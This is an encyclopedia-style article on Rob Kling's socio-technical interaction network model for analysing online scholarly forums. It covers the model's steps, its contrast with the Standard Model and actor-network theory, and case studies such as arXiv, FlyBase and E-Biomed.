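# Rob Kling's socio-technical interaction network (STIN) model

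## What the model is and what it was meant to correct

The socio-technical interaction network (STIN) model represents an online system together with the people, organisations, money, rules and equipment that keep it going. Rob Kling, an American computer scientist who spent most of his career studying computing in organisations, developed it at Indiana University with Geoffrey McKim, Adam King and others. Its main statement is *A bit more to it* (2003), a journal article by Kling, McKim and King on why some online forums for scholars last and others fail. The model belongs to social informatics, the study of how people design and use information technologies in particular institutional and cultural settings, and of the consequences.

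### Who is inside the laboratory

Kling's group studied several systems, including the collaboratory, a laboratory whose scientists work together while far from one another and from the equipment. The computer scientist William Wulf had defined it as "a center without walls", where researchers could reach colleagues, instruments, data and digital libraries from anywhere. Kling, McKim and colleagues (2000), in *Scientific Collaboratories as Socio-Technical Interaction Networks*, pointed out that Wulf's laboratory is empty before its users arrive and after they leave. They likened this picture to a party around a layer cake, where the technologies are the cake and social life begins when the guests arrive to eat it.

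James Myers described the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory differently. Each major instrument there has a scientist who works with it before any outside researcher comes and stays afterwards. The outside researcher has to find out that the instrument exists, learn what it can do, contact the local staff, win their trust and perhaps take some training. Sample-preparation procedures and instrument settings were usually in a paper notebook on site. After the data are collected, the researcher still needs help from people who know how that instrument's data behave. Software for running the experiment remotely covers only one of these steps.

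Wulf's picture implies that better instruments and faster connections should attract scientists to a collaboratory, while Myers's implies that even a fine microscope may go unused if the scientist working beside it is unhelpful. The director of one materials-science collaboratory told Kling and colleagues that rare equipment had drawn some outside scientists at first, but that by the late 1990s, when similar equipment was available elsewhere, they came for his skill and helpfulness as a collaborator. This is one director's account of his own appeal, but it fits Myers's picture better than Wulf's.

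In the 2003 article, Kling and colleagues defined a STIN as a network that includes people and organisations, equipment, data, resources (such as money, skill and status), documents and messages, legal arrangements and the means of enforcing them, and flows of resources. The relations among these elements are social, economic and political as well as technical. The network can include people who never use the system. A model of an electronic journal, for example, includes the promotion and tenure committee at an author's university, because authors decide where to publish partly by guessing what such a committee will think of the journal.

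### From the web of computing to the STIN

Kling (1944–2003) specialised in artificial intelligence as a graduate student at Stanford, taught computer science at Wisconsin and then at the University of California, Irvine, and moved to Indiana in 1996, according to Indiana University's *Rob Kling Passes Away May 15th, 2003* (2003). The Los Angeles Times, in *Rob Kling, 58; Specialist in Computers’ Societal Effect*, reported that people regarded him as the founding father of social informatics. Kling (1999), in *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?*, compared the field to urban studies or gerontology, which are defined by a topic rather than a particular method. The label "social informatics" was partly practical, because the relevant studies were scattered across the journals of several disciplines and used different vocabularies.

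Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s asked whether computers would centralise or decentralise organisations, and whether they would improve or degrade work. They found examples of each outcome, and much depended on who had power in the workplace. For example, secretaries sometimes gained more from computerisation than back-room bank clerks who processed transactions. Kling took this as evidence against technological determinism, the belief that a technology's features fix its social effects.

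Kling and Scacchi (1982), in *The Web of Computing*, contrasted two models for analysing a computer system. A discrete-entity analyst looks at the machine or program and its formal capabilities, and assumes that staff, electricity, training and goodwill will be available when needed. A web analyst treats the system as an ensemble of equipment, techniques, people and organisational arrangements with a history, and assumes that some necessary resources will be scarce or controlled by others.

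Their example was a proposed freeway from a city through its suburbs to a rural resort. A discrete-entity analyst treats the number of trips as fixed and concludes that the new road will relieve congestion on the old ones. A web analyst knows from earlier highway projects that a faster road may attract more drivers, and so may expect traffic to grow and rush-hour journeys to take about as long as before. A politically minded web analyst would also ask whose land the road crosses.

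Kling and Scacchi illustrated the contrast at length with Audiola, a composite audio manufacturer based on firms they had studied. At first, Audiola installs an inventory program, accuracy rises from 80 to 94 per cent, and the system pays for itself within a year. A discrete-entity analyst could explain this success. Then the staff who understand the program leave for better jobs, nobody has documented it, the parts inventory doubles, and work for paying customers takes priority on an overloaded minicomputer. Production controllers go back to scheduling by hand. The program's formal capabilities do not explain this decline, though Kling and Scacchi cautioned that a composite combining so many troubles could not test either model.

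Kling (1993), in *Behind the Terminal*, later reduced the web model to three things an analyst must trace: the social relations among those who influence a system, the infrastructure available to support it, and the history of commitments behind it. Meyer (2006), in *Socio-Technical Interaction Networks*, described the STIN as a more fully developed version of this model. His paper is the first general assessment of the approach by someone other than its originators, though he was then a doctoral researcher at the Indiana centre named after Kling, whom he counted as his mentor.

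### The Standard Model

In their 2003 article, Kling and colleagues describe what they call the Standard Model, which developed from the discrete-entity model. It concerns electronic scholarly communication forums, which are any computer-based places where scholars exchange work, including online journals, preprint servers, shared databases and collaboratories. Its two axioms are that a forum's information-processing features, such as its speed, reach and search tools, determine its value to scholars, and that its users are individuals who weigh those features when deciding whether to adopt it.

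If both axioms hold, electronic forums should be cheap to run, quick to publish and open to anyone with a connection. They should also spread easily between fields, since scholars in every field work with data and write to one another. Among those the article cites for such expectations are the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, the physicist Paul Ginsparg, who founded the preprint server arXiv, and the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko. Some scientists held that it was "just a matter of time" before every discipline published as physicists did on arXiv. Wulf went further and wrote that "the paper document is dead; we are just not aware of it yet".

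Kling (2000), in *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change*, argued that this reasoning implies scholars would adopt the new media fairly uniformly and would prefer one journal to another because of features such as richer cross-links or fuller data sets. Kling and McKim (2000) took the title of *Not Just a Matter of Time* from the believers' phrase, and reported that the shift to electronic media varied between fields and between forms of communication.

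If the Standard Model is right, a funder can pay for a few well-made pilot projects, let them establish best practice, and expect everyone else to copy them at little cost. The collaboratory paper drew the opposite conclusion from studies in which organisations had adopted almost identical technologies in very different ways. Each group may have to work out its own arrangements, in which case local development would stay expensive even as hardware gets cheaper.

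### A third view, and how the STIN differs from it

Many people had objected to purely technical accounts before Kling, and many of them already used the word "socio-technical". Kling acknowledged in a note to *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?* that psychologists first associated with the Tavistock Institute in London had promoted the term from the 1950s to the 1970s. They wanted to improve factory work by designing the technology and the work group together. In writing on collaboratories, the word had come to describe a stack, with networks and tools in the lower layers and human behaviour on top. Wulf's laboratory is an example. The layered view includes social life, which the Standard Model mostly leaves out, but only among the people using the tools.

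The three views differ on who counts as an actor, what infrastructure consists of, what role money plays and what makes a forum legitimate.

| | Standard Model | Layered socio-technical view | STIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Individual users responding to features | Users dealing with one another through the tools | Anyone whose actions shape the forum, including funders, editors and resident scientists |
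| Infrastructure | Equipment, assumed to be adequate | The technical layers beneath the users | Equipment together with the skilled people who tune, repair and explain it |
| Money | Falling costs of hardware and distribution | Outside the layers | Funding and business model, on which the forum's survival depends |
| Legitimacy | Follows from usefulness | Outside the layers | Depends on trust, on the standing of editors and sponsors, and on how employers judge the work |

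The attention to money came out of fieldwork. Kling's group read everything they could find about the forums and looked at those on the web, but they still could not tell who paid for them or which institutions backed them. Between March 1998 and November 1999, they learned this by interviewing the people who ran the forums, and they reported that these facts turned out to be crucial pieces of their models.

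Because the model includes a wider range of actors, the STIN literature also uses "interactor" instead of "user", meaning anyone whose actions shape a forum, even if they never log in. Kling thought "user" was a bland word for people as different as an author, a reader and a member of a journal's production staff.

### "Highly" but not completely intertwined

Kling's group held that technology in use and the social world around it make each other what they are. One of their examples was a web discussion board for a university class. Its access controls determine who may read and who may write, so a social relation is built into the software. Social conventions, such as whether students may post jokes, also shape what the board is in practice. Social organisations depend on technology too. Without its buildings, heating, food supply and records, Indiana University would consist of 35,000 students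 and several thousand staff outdoors in Bloomington, able to organise themselves only by word of mouth.

With the qualification "but not completely", Kling and colleagues stopped short of claiming that the social and the technical are entangled everywhere. They thought entanglement was common enough, especially around complex technologies, for analysts to look for it. An analyst may ask how a router maker's marketing strategy affected the way the router handles addresses, or may simply treat the router as a plain artefact. In 2000 they still distinguished ordinary STIN models, which could treat such equipment as plain artefacts, from "highly intertwined" ones. By 2003, in a passage that Meyer quotes, they called a high degree of intertwining fundamental to all STIN modelling. Dropping the distinction removed some of the guidance on when analysts can stop looking for social influences on the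 equipment.

The group preferred "network" to "system" because nobody designs these arrangements as a whole. They are loosely organised, their parts belong to other networks as well, and participants can rearrange them. The word is a metaphor, and a diagram of nodes and lines shows only part of what it covers. For example, an author usually depends on a journal editor, who manages the reviews, but the editor may pursue an author who has exciting results, and an old friendship or quarrel between them can change the relation again. The diagram shows the same line in each case. People whom a forum shuts out appear only as the white space between nodes, as Meyer observed.

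### Differences from actor-network theory

Kling and colleagues took much of this from actor-network theory, an approach linked with the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Its practitioners trace how the backers of a scientific claim or a machine enlist allies, and they count both people and things as actors. The 2003 article has an appendix on how the STIN model differs from actor-network theory.

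Actor-network theory in its original form had one driving social process, in which some parties try to enrol others in a central project. That suits the launch of a new technology but is less helpful for a forum that has been running for years, where most of the recruiting is over and the work consists of paying for servers and finding reviewers. A STIN analyst assumes no single process and has to specify the relations and what drives them in each case. The criticism does not apply to every actor-network study because, as noted in the collaboratory paper, actor-network researchers work in several different ways. On the contrast between the two approaches, Meyer quotes the information systems scholars Wanda Orlikowski and Suzanne Iacono, who wrote that Latour theorises how new technologies come to be, while Kling and Walt Scacchi theorise how they come to be used.

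The STIN model also treats agency differently from Latour and his colleagues, who were willing to say that a door-closer acts. Kling and colleagues described themselves as "much more conservative" about attributing action to things. Equipment is part of a STIN and affects what happens there, but only people and organisations have interests and make choices.

The remaining difference is procedural. An actor-network researcher typically follows the actors and discovers the network along the way, whereas a STIN analyst tries to identify the likely participants before fieldwork starts, using what is already known about the setting. The eight-step procedure for building a model begins with this task. Kling and colleagues complained in 2000 that actor-network theory gave little guidance on how to draw a network or on which enrolments mattered most.

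They supported the complaint with a thought experiment. A university wants to build some community among graduate students scattered across many departments, and it can set up an email list, a web discussion board, a fortnightly lunch or a support group for those writing dissertations. They argued that actor-network theory offers no way to choose among these. A STIN analyst would foresee that students read email often but that messages from the list compete with more urgent ones, that a student who finds the web board empty will wait longer before looking again, and that both leave a written record, which is awkward when students like to discuss their professors. These predictions are sensible, but they come from knowing graduate students, and an experienced administrator who had never heard of a STIN might make the same ones. The model's contribution is that designers who use it have to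 take such knowledge into account.

### Is the Standard Model a straw man?

One can fairly ask whether anyone believed the Standard Model, since refuting a caricature proves little. Kling and Scacchi had raised the same worry in 1982 about the discrete-entity model, the rival to their own web model, when they asked whether they had "stacked the deck". They denied it, but conceded that hardly any analyst ignores social context altogether and said they were using the rival model as a "foil". They also cited works that took the discrete-entity view, including a monograph by Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff and five recent textbooks on management information systems, and they knew of no such textbook written mainly from the web point of view. In 1993 Kling called both models "ideal constructs".

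The 2003 article describes the Standard Model as common but not universal in discussions of electronic forums. Its citations to Harnad, Ginsparg and Odlyzko give some support to this claim about published opinion. But three years earlier, Kling had written that even the strongest proponents of electronic journals agreed that technical design alone could not ensure a journal's quality. They disagreed about how to attract good papers, and all their proposals relied on some social analysis. Interpreted strictly, the Standard Model was therefore not the considered view of its best-known supposed adherents.

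It does describe how some people built things. Kling's best example is Zoltan Nadasdy of Rutgers University, who in 1997 started *The Electronic Journal of Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, a journal meant to run without editors. Software formatted the submissions, anonymous readers scored them, and acceptance depended on a monthly average of the scores. Nadasdy invited about 100 senior scientists to contribute. A few replied with encouragement, but none sent a paper. By the end of 1999 the site had six articles up for review and had accepted none. Nadasdy said that he had shown the concept to work and that "people just have to come around to use it".

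Over the same years, *Electronic Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* accepted 58 articles, though as far as Kling could see its technology worked no better for the purpose. Its authors answered signed questions in public, senior members of a European research association sat on its board, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences printed an annual volume. Kling explained the two outcomes after he knew them, and the journals differed in so many ways that the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Still, Nadasdy's journal is hard to dismiss as evidence that somebody held the Standard Model and acted on it.

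Kling found the same conviction in business. In 1989 the consulting firm Price Waterhouse bought 10,000 copies of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions. The executive in charge thought its value was so obvious that showing the consultants examples might only limit their imagination. Few junior consultants bothered to learn the program, because they had to charge nearly all their hours to clients and would have needed to bill somebody $3,000 to $4,500 for the time it took.

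In 2006, Meyer asked whether the Standard Model was a straw man and whether the STIN approach needs "something to demolish". He answered that setting up a Standard Model is part of the critical outlook of social informatics and of the storytelling that makes its arguments accessible across disciplines. Kling liked to begin with what everyone believes, bring in data that cast doubt on it, and then tell a better story. Robbin and Day (2006), in *On Rob Kling*, likewise traced Kling's idea of the critical to the gap between what enthusiasts and professionals claimed for computers and what happened.

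This explains why a Standard Model is useful, but it doesn't answer the charge that a given one is inaccurate, and caricatures work especially well in stories. Meyer's own examples show the risk. He credits Kristin Eschenfelder and Lynn Chase with identifying the Standard Model of research on corporate web systems, but mentions in a footnote that they never used the term. The accuracy of each Standard Model therefore has to be established separately, by citing people who held it or projects that relied on it. Kling and his co-authors partly did this for scholarly forums. They had less of a case against the more moderate view, common among the advocates themselves, that good technology and good papers would together be enough.

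## How to build a STIN model, step by step

Four assumptions lie behind the procedure for building a STIN model. Meyer quotes them from the 2003 article, and in plainer words they are:

- There is no meaningful way to separate the social side of a system from the technical side.
- Theories of social behaviour should influence choices about technical design.
- Participants have many overlapping relationships outside the technology, which may give them conflicting commitments.
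- Sustainability and routine operation are critical.

Meyer notes that the assumptions about design and sustainability are normative, since they express what Kling thought builders ought to care about. They also lead an analyst to look beyond a journal's launch and ask, for instance, who will format its articles in the fifth year. Meyer considers the assumption about overlapping relationships the key to what the approach adds. For example, an author submitting a paper may also be an employee hoping for promotion, an old friend of the editor and a member of the society that publishes a rival journal.

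### Deciding what belongs in the network

If every participant has other commitments that involve still more people, the network has no natural boundary. Kling had met this problem in 1993 with the web model. He observed that an analyst could always widen the setting, until a study of one university's computers included the industrial development of the United States. He proposed adding people, equipment, places or periods to an analysis if the participants depend on them, if the participants consider them when deciding what to do, or if they constrain the participants, whether or not the participants are aware of it.

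Kling applied the tests to word processing in a small university research project. Until mid-1989 the project had no laser printer, so its staff used printers in two other units, each available on a different schedule and under different conditions. The people who controlled access to those printers belonged in the analysis because the staff depended on them, as did the people who would receive the project's letters and questionnaires, because the staff wrote with them in mind. The tests excluded "advanced industrial societies since 1900" from the analysis.

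A STIN has two kinds of link, resource dependency and account taking. A resource dependency is a direct link in which one party relies on another for money, data, labour or standing. In 2000, Kling and colleagues gave as examples funders and grantees, employers and employees, and a journal's publishers, editors, reviewers and authors. Tracing these links shows who pays for a forum and who does the unnoticed work of keeping it useful.

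Account taking is an indirect link in which one system serves as a reference point for another. Designers may imitate the reference system, distinguish theirs from it or work around it. Kling and Covi (1996), in *Electronic Journals and Legitimate Media in the Systems of Scholarly Communication*, described an early online journal whose practices fit all three. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* imitated paper journals so closely that a printed article looked like a photocopy from a bound volume, with headers and final page numbers. It differed from paper journals by releasing articles on acceptance and allowing appendices with runnable programs and data. Libraries had difficulty cataloguing electronic files, so the journal worked around this through a commercial publisher that sold them an annual printed volume.

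In the 2000 paper, Kling and colleagues used the term "account taking" more broadly, to cover people as well as systems. Scientists take account of peers in competing laboratories, programme directors who review their proposals, and journal editors, none of whom need belong to the collaboration under study. This broader sense brings in the promotion and tenure committee, because authors take account of it even though it exchanges nothing with the journal.

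Kling's third test, constraint, has no link of its own in the STIN, so it is unclear where an analyst should put, for example, an indexing service whose rules exclude a journal when the journal's editor has never heard of those rules.

### When to stop opening up nodes

After drawing the network, an analyst still has to decide how closely to examine each part. In 2000, Kling and colleagues accepted that some nodes would stay unexamined, but they gave no rule for choosing which. Kling's 1993 chapter is more useful. He advised following the chain of suppliers and skilled helpers outward from a computing resource, and including anything whose improvement would greatly improve the resource's output or whose failure would harm it.

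For an online journal, the server passes the failure test, so the analyst should find out who maintains it and what happens when that person is away. The analyst can ignore the server's circuitry if any ordinary machine would work as well. Kling and colleagues also did little to break down the tenure committee. They described it as a placeholder for anyone who reviews an author's publications, and suggested that a fuller diagram might add department chairs, deans and grant review committees. An analyst would have to separate these people only if they judged electronic journals differently.

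Kling accepted that a network's useful boundaries depend on what the analyst is trying to explain. Two competent analysts may therefore draw different networks around the same journal without either being wrong.

### The eight steps

The 2003 article has eight heuristics for building a model:

1. List the interactors who might matter.
2. Sort them into core groups.
3. Work out what incentives each group has.
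4. Look for excluded actors and undesired interactions.
5. Survey the forums in which people already communicate.
6. Trace the flows of resources.
7. Find the architectural choice points.
8. Relate each choice point to the social and technical characteristics of the network.

Kling and colleagues called the steps illustrative, and their order is not strict. The article lists resource flows and choice points in one order and explains them in the other. In *Towards Anticipating IS Consequences*, Letch and Carroll (2008) grouped the steps into three activities: analyzing stakeholders (the first three steps), analyzing the relationships in the network (the next three), and analyzing the network's trajectory, or where it might go from here (the last two). They also found some of the steps imprecise about what an analyst should do.

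A new electronic-only journal can illustrate the steps. Its main participants, taken from Kling and colleagues, are authors, editors, reviewers, readers, publishing staff, libraries and the tenure committee. The other details of the set-up are hypothetical. The journal belongs to a social science in the late 1990s and has a two-year grant from a foundation. Its editor works at a large research university, the editor's department provides the server, and a graduate student formats the articles. The evidence about scholars' habits comes mostly from Kling and Covi, who wrote when most academics saw electronic publishing as experimental at best.

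### Interactors, core groups and incentives

Before doing any fieldwork, the analyst lists everyone who might shape the journal. This list draws on general knowledge of the field, such as who edits its journals, which societies and libraries support them and how universities promote people. In 1993 Kling advised starting with who the key actors are and what they do, and leaving the equipment until later. The editor's own list would probably contain the people with a reason to visit the site, such as authors, reviewers and readers. It would omit the tenure committee, the foundation, the librarians who decide whether to catalogue the journal and the person who looks after the server. An analyst who doesn't know the field may also omit them, and so never think to interview them.

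The analyst next sorts these people into groups whose members behave alike towards the journal. Job titles are a poor guide to this. Kling and Covi counted more than 2,000 four-year colleges and universities in the United States, of which fewer than 200 had vigorous research programmes across the campus. Staff at many of the others still had to publish something to get tenure. "Authors" therefore include people who want the leading scholars in their field to read them and people who mainly need a publication on their record. The analyst has to decide whether that difference matters enough to split the group. For this journal it does, because the two kinds of author would respond differently to an unknown journal. Some people also belong to several groups. The same professor may be an author, a reviewer and a member of a tenure committee within a year.

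The analyst then works out why each group would take part and why it would continue. Letch and Carroll liken this step to defining the business model that sustains people's interest over time. The evidence includes promotion rules, publication records and interviews. Kling and Covi argued that scholars cared more about reaching peers they valued than about reaching a larger but less influential audience. The most eminent scientists had the least to gain from a new electronic journal. Those ranked slightly below them wanted to publish in the same places, and so on down to people who had trouble publishing in good journals and had less to lose. If that is right, the new journal's first submissions would tend to come from this last group, which would confirm the suspicions of everyone ranked above them.

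People in the network may not share the designer's goals, and it is easy to go wrong at this step by assuming that they do. The editor values speed and worldwide access, and may conclude that a sceptical tenure committee is hostile to progress. Letch and Carroll point to a different reading based on the "ecology of games", an idea from the study of local politics that Kling's group drew on. In this view, people in the same territory are often playing different games and don't want to change what the others are doing. The committee may just need to judge a candidate from another specialty in a way that a dean will accept, which is easier when the journal has an established title. Better software at the new journal would not help with this.

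### Exclusions, existing forums and resource flows

The step on excluded actors and undesired interactions is the least developed. Letch and Carroll observed that the 2003 article's explanation covers undesired interactions but never mentions excluded actors. Undesired interactions are fairly easy to recognise once participants complain about them or try to prevent them, as physicists did when they turned a control-room camera towards the ceiling. At the electronic journal, an author might fear that a colleague on the tenure committee will see the web address on a reprint and dismiss the article without reading it. The analyst must specify who finds an interaction undesirable, because the editor may welcome one that an author wants to avoid.

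Excluded people are harder to identify, since countless people have nothing to do with any given journal. A workable rule, though not one from the article, is to count as excluded anyone who would plausibly take part if some identifiable arrangement were different. Scholars without a network connection in their offices would qualify. They would not all be at poor institutions, since Kling and Covi reported that some campuses faced daunting costs in cabling old stone buildings. Kling's group interviewed people who had shaped the forums. Such people are unlikely to know much about those who never got in, so an analyst has to look elsewhere for informants on exclusion.

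The fifth step is to identify how people already communicate, including without computers. Kling and Covi reported that scholars usually followed the work of 10 to 50 colleagues or laboratories, and often heard of new results through conversation, conferences, reviewing and drafts from friends. Some active scientists therefore dismissed journals as "old news". The new journal's speed would thus be worth less to well-connected scholars than the editor expects, and more to those outside their circle. The analyst must decide whether the journal would replace an existing forum, add to it or compete with it for attention. When E-Biomed, an archive for biomedical papers, was proposed, the existing forums had gatekeepers with their own interests.

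An analyst can misjudge this step by comparing the new journal only with other electronic ones. Habits in one medium may not carry over to another, even among people comfortable with computers. Molecular biologists routinely shared DNA sequences through an online database, yet Kling and Covi found that they circulated preprints on paper.

Identifying resource flows means finding out who supplies the journal with what, and what would happen if they stopped. Meyer reports that Kling thought of it as "following the money", but labour and prestige also count. The analyst needs to interview people, as Kling's group did, because documents and websites may not reveal a forum's business model or institutional links. In 2000 they described asking about funding, governance, intended and actual audiences, the forum's role in its field, how people judged its success and what had led to new features.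 Meyer warns that the results depend heavily on the investigator's skill in getting people to talk and on access to the right organisations.

In the journal example, an interview might reveal that the grant pays the graduate student and that the department provides the server free because its current head likes the project. Neither fact would appear on the website, and either arrangement could end within two years. The editor might plan to charge for subscriptions after that, but Kling and Covi give reason to doubt that plan, since academic libraries were cancelling journals and reluctant to add new ones. A scholarly society would be a more promising sponsor, because membership dues pay for a range of services and it can move money among them.

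A list of flows does not show which ones matter most. Letch and Carroll found that STIN models do not rank priorities or represent hierarchies of power. The student who formats articles and the foundation that pays for the work would both appear as nodes with links, although only the foundation could end the project.

### Choice points and the configuration they favour

An architectural choice point is a technical feature or social arrangement for which the designer can choose among alternatives, such as the file format of the articles or the method of reviewing them. An analyst can find choice points by asking the designers which alternatives they considered and by comparing similar forums whose designers made different decisions. Kling and Covi noted, for instance, that *Public Access Computer Systems Review* sold an annual paper volume, as the artificial intelligence journal did, but distributed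 its articles online as plain text. The printouts did not look like genuine journal articles.

The analyst must also judge which choices are still open. Letch and Carroll studied a driver-licensing system after it was in place, so they could do little more than evaluate decisions that others had already made. A system can be hard to change even when everyone wants to change it. Kling wrote in 1993 that the US Social Security Administration had tried and failed at least three times in 15 years to overhaul a payments system from the 1950s. A new journal has far more choices open, but it loses some of them once authors have cited its page numbers and libraries have catalogued its title. This step is therefore most valuable before launch, although the analyst then has the least direct evidence about how people will behave.

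In the final step, the analyst uses the findings from the earlier steps to judge how the alternatives at each choice point would fare. For the new journal, authors' incentives and tenure committees' habits favour an article that looks like any other when printed. If libraries can readily catalogue a bound volume and authors find one reassuring, the editor should probably drop the original plan to publish only electronically.

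Several of these recommendations follow the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and one success in computer science is weak evidence that they would suit a journal in another field. Readers of the AI journal already shared a typesetting format and had free or subsidised network access at work. Kling and Covi suggested that journals in many other fields could instead post articles in several word-processor formats. But these files may break across pages differently on different machines, which would spoil the fixed page numbers, so the social science editor would have to choose between files that are easy to open and files that look like the printed page. Articles that keep to the printed page also cannot use links within the text. The method has no formula for weighing these considerations, and an analyst who already favours one design can easily find social characteristics to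 support it.

The table gives the configuration the analysis favours for the example. The comparisons between alternatives are all illustrative, and the last column gives the source of each recommendation.

| Choice point | Alternatives | Favoured configuration | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of articles | Plain text, or pages laid out as in print | Laid-out pages with fixed numbers, since readers print articles and career reviewers see the printouts | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* |
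| Title | With or without the word "electronic" | Without it, to avoid prompting doubts about quality | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* |
| Paper edition | None, or an annual bound volume | An annual volume that libraries can buy and catalogue | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* |
| Data and programs | Within the article, or in appendices | Optional online appendices, so that the article itself stays conventional | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* |
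| Editorial board | Willing volunteers, or established scholars | Established scholars whose names tenure committees will recognise | Inferred from Kling and colleagues on editors' prestige |
| Funding after the grant | Subscriptions, or a sponsoring society | A sponsoring society | Inferred from Kling and Covi on library budgets and society dues |

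## What the models showed in scholarly forums

Kling, McKim and King based their 2003 article on documents and about 30 one- to two-hour interviews with people who had shaped electronic forums. They drew concepts from this material and then checked them against the same material. This is ordinary practice in qualitative research, but it can only show that the concepts fit the forums they came from.

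They described four forums twice, first as someone who held the Standard Model would see them and then as STINs.

### arXiv and the librarians behind it

Physicists posted their own papers to arXiv, usually when they submitted them to a journal, and by 2002 the server held about 195,000 articles. Under the Standard Model, arXiv succeeded because it was fast and free, and other fields could simply copy it.

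The STIN also includes SPIRES-HEP, a database of the high-energy physics literature with over 400,000 records in 2002. Librarians at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) maintained the records, and staff at DESY, a German accelerator laboratory, indexed the papers. Such curation, which means selecting, correcting and indexing records, keeps a collection useful, but physicists who found a paper in seconds had no reason to think about the people doing it. A field that copied arXiv's software would still need somebody to employ curators.

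A preprint server would also need authors willing to show unfinished work to strangers. Kling and McKim noted that high-energy physicists had sent their drafts to paper clearinghouses for decades, and that the first electronic servers used email and file transfer before the web existed. This counts against the popular explanation that physicists took to online preprints because one of their laboratories had invented the web. Kling and McKim also pointed out that dozens of colleagues may review a report from a large experiment before it is posted, so an "unrefereed" paper in that field has often had more readers than a refereed paper elsewhere.

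Internal review can't explain how arXiv started, though, because arXiv began among string theorists, who don't belong to collaborations of several hundred people with a formal process for approving papers. According to Physics Today (2026), the string theorist Joanne Cohn began emailing unpublished manuscripts to others in her field in 1989, and Ginsparg automated the service in 1991. The older habit of exchanging drafts is a better explanation.

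### FlyBase and ISWorld

FlyBase is a shared database for biologists who study the fruit fly *Drosophila*. It holds genetic maps, genomic data, a bibliography, researchers' addresses and lists of which laboratories supply which flies. Under the Standard Model, its value would depend on how much information it holds and how easily biologists can search it.

The STIN model of FlyBase includes its dependence on grants, which were mainly for new development. Keeping existing records correct is a permanent expense, but it is hard to present as new. The people running the database therefore had a reason to keep adding features, whether or not biologists had asked for them, because new features brought in the money that supported the rest of the work. Each added feature then needed upkeep too. Kling, McKim and King named two different organisations as the main funder, an inconsistency that matters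 because their analysis depends on knowing who pays.

ISWorld was a website for researchers in information systems, a field that studies how organisations use computers and is based mostly in business schools. It collected links, course syllabuses, research tools and other material. The Standard Model explains the site by the low cost of web publishing, but ISWorld also relied on volunteers, who each looked after a section, finding links and replacing dead ones. In return, they received titles. An academic could list a section editorship on a CV, where it might count as service to the profession.

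An editorship is worth little unless colleagues respect the organisation that grants it. Kling and McKim reported that ISWorld listed eight scholarly societies as co-founders and was sponsored by *MIS Quarterly*, the field's leading journal. This backing helped make ISWorld's editorships worth having, and they cost it almost nothing. The arrangement would be harder to copy in a field where universities give no credit for editing a web page.

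### The camera in the control room

The fourth case was a particle-physics collaboration called CONVEX. Collaborations in this field could have more than 400 members from over 30 institutions, most of them far from the detector at any given time. Under the Standard Model of scholarly forums, the more these remote members can see of the experiment over the internet, the better. CONVEX had a camera in its control room, but the physicists working shifts there turned it toward the ceiling.

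The camera failed because it worked as its designers intended. It helped the people watching at the expense of the shift workers being watched, and the shift workers could reach it. The episode is small, but it shows this kind of failure more directly than the other cases do. A designer who had asked the shift workers beforehand might have pointed the camera at the instruments or left it out.

Kling, McKim and King chose the four cases because they illustrate the model well, but the cases are a weak test of it. The concepts came from the same interviews as the cases, and the three wrote both descriptions of each forum while believing that one of the two was inadequate. They acknowledged that the model yields no strong predictions. arXiv, FlyBase and ISWorld were also still running, so the cases cannot show whether forums that closed had lacked curators, steady funding or respected sponsors.

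Kling and McKim mentioned some forums that did get into trouble. The Genome Database, which supported the mapping phase of the Human Genome Project, lost its funding because its sponsors saw too little value in it for their own constituencies. In December 1998 a bioinformatics centre at a Toronto children's hospital agreed to pay for its curation and data collection, which saved it from closing. This case fits the emphasis on money. The Worm Community System, a database for biologists who study the nematode *C. elegans*, fits that emphasis less well. Biologists abandoned it because it was complicated and technically demanding, and moved to a simpler database that suited their laboratory routines. Features mattered a good deal in that case, but identifying which ones requires knowing the biologists' routines.

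### Why fields might go on differing

Kling and McKim argued in 2000 that if forums depend on arrangements like these, fields with different arrangements should end up with different forums. They expected the differences to last about 20 years, because many newly tenured academics would still be writing and reviewing at the end of that period, and because graduate students tended to pick up their supervisors' attitudes to electronic sources.

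Their explanation was mainly about trust. Readers have to trust that a report is competent and worth their time. Authors have to trust that sharing it won't damage their careers, for instance because a faster laboratory takes the idea further and publishes first. Kling and McKim thought that four characteristics of a field affected this trust:

- **The cost of research.** Expensive projects involve large teams, which review their own reports before release.
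- **How visible ongoing work is.** Physicists know about major experiments long before the results come out, so a draft gives away less. Few sociologists know what others are working on outside their immediate circle.
- **Ties to industry.** Possible patents and trade secrets make researchers slower to share.
- **How concentrated the journals are.** Astrophysicists relied on three or four major journals, while neurologists had well over 100, so a paper in astrophysics was more likely to reach everyone concerned.

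They had identified these characteristics from earlier interviews in about ten disciplines and were still testing them. With so few fields and four overlapping causes, it would be hard to tell which cause was responsible.

Scholarly societies reinforced the differences through their rules. The American Psychological Association told authors in 1996 not to put manuscripts on the internet at any stage, and the American Chemical Society treated anything posted on a web page as already published. The Association for Computing Machinery let authors post preprints on their own servers. A survey of scholars in nine disciplines in the United States and Canada, reported in *Scholarly Communication*, found that 18 per cent used at least one such archive. Physicists used them most and chemists least, which fits their societies' rules, though a society may also adopt a strict rule because its members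 already dislike preprints.

Ginsparg, by contrast, predicted in 1999 that within one or two decades serious research biologists would have moved to some form of unified global archive, because "it is the best way to communicate knowledge". An attempt to build one was already under way.

### How E-Biomed became PubMed Central

In May 1999 Harold Varmus, the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), proposed a free online archive called E-Biomed. It would hold both articles that editorial boards had reviewed and, in a separate part, preprints that had passed a basic screening. Authors would post their own preprints and keep the copyright. Ginsparg had persuaded the two scientists who first drafted the plan to model it on arXiv.

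Kling, Fortuna and King (2001), in *The Remarkable Transformation of E-Biomed into PubMed Central*, followed what happened next through press reports, accounts of meetings and the 269 messages that the NIH posted in an online comment forum. They sorted the 224 respondents by how they had identified themselves. The largest groups and the most relevant smaller ones were as follows; many of the counts are approximate.

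| Respondents | Number | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | over 90 | 55 | 25 |
| Doctors without an academic post | over 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Journal editors | over 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Librarians | over 10 | 7 | 0 |
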